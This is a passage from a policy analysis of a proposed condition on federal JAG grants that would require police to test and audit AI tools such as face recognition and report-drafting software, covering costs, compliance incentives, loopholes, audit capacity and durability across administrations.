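The Justice Department could impose part of this now. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 10152. Description*, every program that JAG funds must have a "program assessment component" that follows guidelines from the Attorney General, who must coordinate them with the National Institute of Justice. The Attorney General could use the guidelines to set out how police should assess AI that they buy with the grant. This is firmer authority than the department's general power to administer JAG. But the Attorney General may waive the assessment for small programs, and police could keep using a tool while they assessed it.

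The draft also covers software that a city bought with its own money, which makes it a policy condition, so Congress would have to write it. Congress would also have to address an older rule in the same chapter. The section just after the U.S. Code's *§ 10227. Title to personal property* provides that nothing in that chapter "or any other Act" authorizes federal officials to exercise "direction, supervision, or control" over a police force. The Justice Department could reply that a city stays in control because it can refuse the grant. A city's lawyers would still cite the rule, so Congress should state that the testing condition applies despite it.

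Of the four constitutional limits on grant conditions, clear notice would take the most drafting, so the draft describes what the software does, avoids the term "AI" and names the tools it excludes. Congress would also have to set a start date. Most departments can take a new award every year, so a term covering all their software would bind them as soon as they accepted one, even while they were still spending older awards under the old terms.

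Recipients may already spend JAG money on "evaluation", but they may spend no more than 10 percent of an award on administrative costs. Pflugerville, Texas, gets $10,290 in fiscal 2026, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *2026 Texas Local JAG Allocations*. If an audit counted as an administrative cost, Pflugerville could spend only $1,029 on it. Congress should classify testing and audits as program costs.

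The JAG reporting clause probably supports incident reports only for tools that police buy with the grant. Congress could extend the duty to other tools, as it recently did with counter-drone equipment. The SAFER SKIES Act lets state and local police detect and disable drones. According to AAAE's *Security Policy Alert* (2026), the Justice Department and DHS issued a rule in July 2026 that implements the act by setting training requirements, limiting which technologies police may use and requiring them to report their actions. Congress should also name the office that collects the AI reports, or the Justice Department might again keep its statisticians out of the reporting process.

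Congress could base the penalty on the procedure that enforces the ban on discrimination in the same chapter of the U.S. Code. The Office of Justice Programs notifies the governor and the mayor, who have 90 days to fix the problem. If they don't, payments are suspended, but only for the program at fault and normally for no more than 120 days. The city can demand a hearing. If it loses, the government can end the payments and seek repayment. The procedure protects cities from hasty cuts, but it could take seven months or more. Congress should therefore require police to stop using an untested tool at once, whether or not the payments continue.

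### Working out the incentive

An agency has a financial reason to comply when

C < p × w × G + B

Here C is the yearly cost of complying, p is the chance that the government finds a violation and imposes the penalty, w is the share of the grant it withholds, and G is the grant. B is the agency's benefit from complying, such as fewer wrongful-arrest lawsuits. Multiplying p, w and G gives the agency's expected loss if it ignores the condition.

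The grant amounts below are close to what Pflugerville and Houston ($2,172,226) get in fiscal 2026, and the other figures are invented. The small town's audit price assumes 20 days of work at $650 a day.

| | Small town | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (G) | $10,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Yearly audit | $13,000 | $90,000 |
| Staff time for testing and incident reports | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Total cost of complying (C) | $15,000 | $120,000 |
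| Own benefit (B) | $2,000 | $50,000 |

Suppose the chance of a penalty is 20 percent. With the draft's 10 percent penalty, the town's expected loss from ignoring the condition is 0.2 × 0.1 × $10,000, or $200 a year. The city's is $44,000. The next table compares the compliance cost with the sum of the expected loss and the agency's own benefit, first for the draft and then for four changes to it.

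| Version | Small town | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| As drafted | $15,000 against $2,200: refuses | $120,000 against $94,000: refuses |
| Extra grant money pays for the audit | $2,000 against $2,200: complies, barely | $30,000 against $94,000: complies |
| Full bar: any untested tool costs the whole award | $15,000 against $4,000: refuses | $120,000 against $490,000: complies |
| Approval before payment (p rises to 95%) | $15,000 against $2,950: refuses | $120,000 against $259,000: complies |
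| Paid audit and approval before payment | $2,000 against $2,950: complies | $30,000 against $259,000: complies |

As drafted, the condition fails in both places. The city would comply only if it put the chance of a penalty above about 32 percent. The town would save money by refusing even if it were certain to lose its whole grant, because complying costs $15,000 and the grant and the benefit together are worth $12,000.

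Paying for the audit fixes this only if the money is extra, because a town that paid the auditor out of its fixed award would have that much less for everything else. At $13,000 for each of the 1,190 local awards, a separate fund would cost about $15.5 million a year, or 5 percent of the JAG program. Larger cities' audits would add to that. The town's result is also sensitive to the assumed benefit. Its expected loss is only $200, so it would refuse if its own benefit were $1,500 instead of $2,000.

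Officials may hesitate to use the full bar, as they have with the much smaller penalty for missing custody-death reports. If they were one-tenth as likely to take a whole award as to take a tenth of one, the chance of a penalty would fall to 2 percent, and the city's expected loss would be $44,000, the same as under the draft.

When approval must come before payment, police gain nothing by failing to report. CMS already requires this approval for Medicaid systems, and JAG requires it for drones. If a recipient's drone paperwork is incomplete, the Bureau of Justice Assistance can still make the award but hold back the money until it approves the certification. A state can't certify on behalf of a town that has not made the same promises itself. For AI, the Bureau could hold back 10 percent of each award until it received the test and audit results. Congress should require this holdback together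 with a paid audit.

The formula leaves out the possible loss of the software, which belongs in C. If a department likes its software but expects it to fail the test, complying means losing a tool that detectives find useful, and that loss may be larger than the audit fee. The departments with the worst software would then have the strongest reason to refuse.

### Ways around the condition

An agency can also comply on paper while changing very little. If the condition covered only software bought with JAG money, a city could pay for its software with local money and spend the grant on something else. JAG recipients must certify that the grant adds to local law enforcement spending and does not replace it, but this swap would probably be allowed because total spending stays the same. The draft prevents this by covering every tool in use. That weakens the link between the condition and the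 grant, and inspectors would have to look at purchases that the grant did not fund. One day of a consultant's time for each local award, at $650 a day, would cost about $774,000 a year.

Relabelling is harder to stop. Congress barred police from using JAG money to buy vehicles other than police cruisers unless the Justice Department certifies that extraordinary circumstances make the purchase essential. Under the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Prohibited Equipment Guidance*, a pickup truck counts as a cruiser if police ordinarily use it for routine patrol. The same truck can be allowed or barred depending on how a department says it will use it. Software is even easier to relabel. A vendor could sell face searches as an "investigative lead service" and a report writer as a "transcription assistant".

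Defining tools by what they produce closes most of this gap, but some products would still be hard to classify. Plain dictation is exempt, for instance, but a dictation program that also rewrites an officer's sentences should not be. The Bureau would need technical staff to rule on such cases, and police might wait months for an answer. A broader definition would require fewer rulings but would force police to test harmless software.

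The draft also lets each department hire its own auditor, so a department could pick a lenient one, as prison agencies can. The Bureau could instead assign auditors and pay them from the fund that small towns need anyway. Repeating 5 percent of the audits with a different auditor would add about 60 audits and $780,000 a year at the small-town price. But if the Bureau ran short of auditors, departments would have to wait for their money.

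### The single audit

The yearly single audit could cover some of this work. A state, city or nonprofit must have one if it spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year. The threshold used to be $750,000, and OMB's proposed rewrite of the grant rules would keep it at $1 million, according to *OMB's 2026 Single Audit and Uniform Guidance Overhaul*, a guide from the accounting firm Pease Bell. The threshold counts money from all federal programs, so a town with a $10,000 JAG award needs a single audit only if its other federal spending brings its total to at least $1 million.

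Auditors work from OMB's Compliance Supplement, which lists the audit objectives for most federal programs (Washington OFM, *2025 OMB Compliance Supplement released*). They check matters such as allowable costs, purchasing, reporting and monitoring of subrecipients, according to CBIZ's guide *Preparing for 2026 Single Audit Changes* (2026). The Supplement also has a "special tests" category for rules that don't fit elsewhere. OMB could put the AI condition there.

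An accountant could check that every covered tool has a published test, that the tested version matches the one on police computers, and that the department filed its incident reports on time. She could also compare software invoices with the department's list of tools. But she could not judge whether the laboratory's photographs resembled the department's security video, or whether an error rate was acceptable. If the Supplement required her to, she would probably accept the vendor's word.

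The single audit could also miss the police grant. Auditors test compliance in detail only for programs they classify as major, mostly based on size and risk. In a city that spends hundreds of millions of federal dollars, a $2.2 million police grant might go unexamined for years.

OMB has also been late issuing the instructions. The 2025 Supplement applies to fiscal years ending on June 30, 2025 or later, according to Thomson Reuters' *November 2025 Single Audit release notes* (2025), but OMB did not issue it until late November 2025. The 2026 edition was still overdue on September 1, 2026, when AICPA's *GAQC Alert No. 503* (2026) advised accountants on how to handle the delay. If an AI rule changed every year, auditors could receive the new version after the year they were supposed to check had ended.

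The best evidence on the quality of single audits is old. Federal and state reviewers examined 208 audits for the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency's *National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007). They estimated that about 49 percent of all single audits were acceptable, with the rest unacceptable or of limited reliability. According to GAO's *Single Audit Quality*, 63.5 percent of the largest audits, those covering at least $50 million of federal spending, were acceptable. The acceptable audits covered 93 percent of the federal money in the sample, so the bad ones were mostly audits of smaller recipients, the kind that police departments in small cities would depend on.

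OMB has since replaced the rules and revised them twice, so audits may have improved. There is less evidence on whether different auditors reach similar results. Zender's dissertation on audits of state governments, *Single Audit Act Findings and their Impact on State Funding Levels*, found only limited evidence that the audits were uniform.

### Who would audit the AI

Specialists would have to make the judgments that accountants can't. There is little published evidence from 2025 or 2026 on what they would charge to audit police AI. The closest firm price is the roughly $1 million that a laboratory charges to test a new voting system. Software vendors could bear a similar cost for testing their products before police use them.

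The yearly audit of each department is harder to price. A specialist may well charge more than the $650 a day in the example. At $2,000 a day, also an invented figure, a 20-day audit would cost $40,000, or four times the small town's grant. Auditing all 1,190 local awards at that rate would cost $47.6 million a year, or 16 percent of the JAG program.

Auditors may also be scarce. At 20 days each, 1,190 audits would take 23,800 working days a year, or about 120 people working full time. The prison program has 253 certified auditors and still has a shortage. AI auditors would need to understand both statistics and police investigations, and no federal agency certifies people for this work. The six AI companies may want some of the same people.

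Vendors' FactSheets are often too vague to rely on, so an auditor would have to run her own tests. That is one reason to expect an audit to take weeks.

Two competent auditors could still disagree. Suppose 5 percent of the reports a tool drafts contain an invented detail, and each auditor reads a different random sample of 200. Chance alone could make their results differ by about 4 percentage points, so one might find 3 percent and the other 7. If the rule allowed 5 percent, the same tool would pass one audit and fail the other. With samples of 2,000, the gap would usually stay within about 1.4 points, but reading ten times as many reports costs much more.

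Auditors may disagree over what counts as an invented detail, and larger samples wouldn't settle that. If a draft turns "he reached toward his belt" into "he reached for a weapon", one auditor might call it an error and another a summary. The Bureau would need written examples of what counts, and should have two people score the same reports to see how often they agree. Matching software is easier to audit, because a second auditor can rerun the same searches.

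### The burden on small departments

Small departments have a strong objection to paying for separate audits. Of the 75 local JAG awards in Texas for fiscal 2026, 44 are for less than $25,000. Those 44 total about $656,000, or 7 percent of the state's local JAG money. A separate $13,000 audit for each would cost $572,000, nearly as much as the grants.

Sharing audits would remove most of that cost. If each audit covered four departments that search the same county or state system, only 11 audits would be needed. Adding two days at each department to check how officers used the results would bring the total to about $200,000. Some towns already share an award. Balch Springs gets $10,400 as part of a Dallas County group whose awards total about $1.08 million. The group must have a single fiscal agent, and it could hire one auditor for all its members.

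Congress could also exempt awards under $25,000 from the yearly audit, much as the Attorney General may waive assessments of small programs, but keep the ban on untested tools. The ban would cost a town little if the vendor paid for the laboratory test. But without the audit, nobody would check whether a small department's detectives treat a match as proof, which was part of what went wrong in Detroit.

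Some towns would stop using the software, or give up a $10,000 grant to keep it. Stopping may be reasonable for a town that runs a few face searches a year and can ask the state police to run them. A town that gave up the grant would no longer be bound by the condition, and a larger penalty would not change that.

### A later administration

A new president could drop the standard, as has happened with limits on police equipment. In 2015 President Obama ordered agencies to ban some equipment from police grants and restrict other types. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, and in 2022 President Biden told agencies to bring the restrictions back. FEMA (2024) applied them to all its grant programs. The Office of Justice Programs' *Prohibited and Controlled Equipment* required police to get approval before buying items such as explosives and certain firearms. President Trump revoked Biden's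 order in January 2025.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance has since announced that the old equipment condition "will no longer be implemented or enforced". But the same grant, JAG, still restricts spending on vehicles, real estate and luxury items, because Congress wrote those limits into the statute. This is the best reason to put the testing duty in a statute, even though the Justice Department could impose part of it sooner.

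A statute would not fully protect the standard. An administration could leave the audit office unstaffed, approve every laboratory that applied, or tell auditors to skip some checks, as prison auditors were told to in 2025. OMB's proposed grant rules would give an administration more discretion. Agencies would have to design programs with goals "aligned with administration policies and priorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). They could also suspend an award whenever they decided that this was in their interest.

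Congress has blocked OMB from finishing the rules, but only until December 11, 2026. The freeze was part of a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). Members of both parties evidently object to giving the executive branch this much control over grants. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also override the rules by statute, and a testing law could do so for its own audits and their funding.

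Private lawsuits would make the standard harder to abandon. Under the discrimination ban in the same chapter as JAG, a victim can sue the city after filing a complaint with the Office of Justice Programs and waiting up to 60 days, and a court can make the city pay the victim's legal fees. If Congress copied this, a man arrested after a match by untested face recognition software could enforce the condition even if the Justice Department had stopped doing so. Cities would also gain more from complying, which raises B in the formula. But some would give up the grant to avoid the lawsuits, and small towns would probably do so first.

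There is also a good argument for letting later administrations change the standard, because the first error limits will probably be wrong. If the statute set those limits, it could force police to keep buying outdated software. Some state laws that cite the 2005 voting machine guidelines may have a similar effect on counties. Congress could instead put the duties to test, publish and report in the statute, and let NIST set the test methods and update them every two years. A president who wanted weaker tests could still press NIST to write them, but the results would be public, and a city could compare its software's scores from before and after the change.
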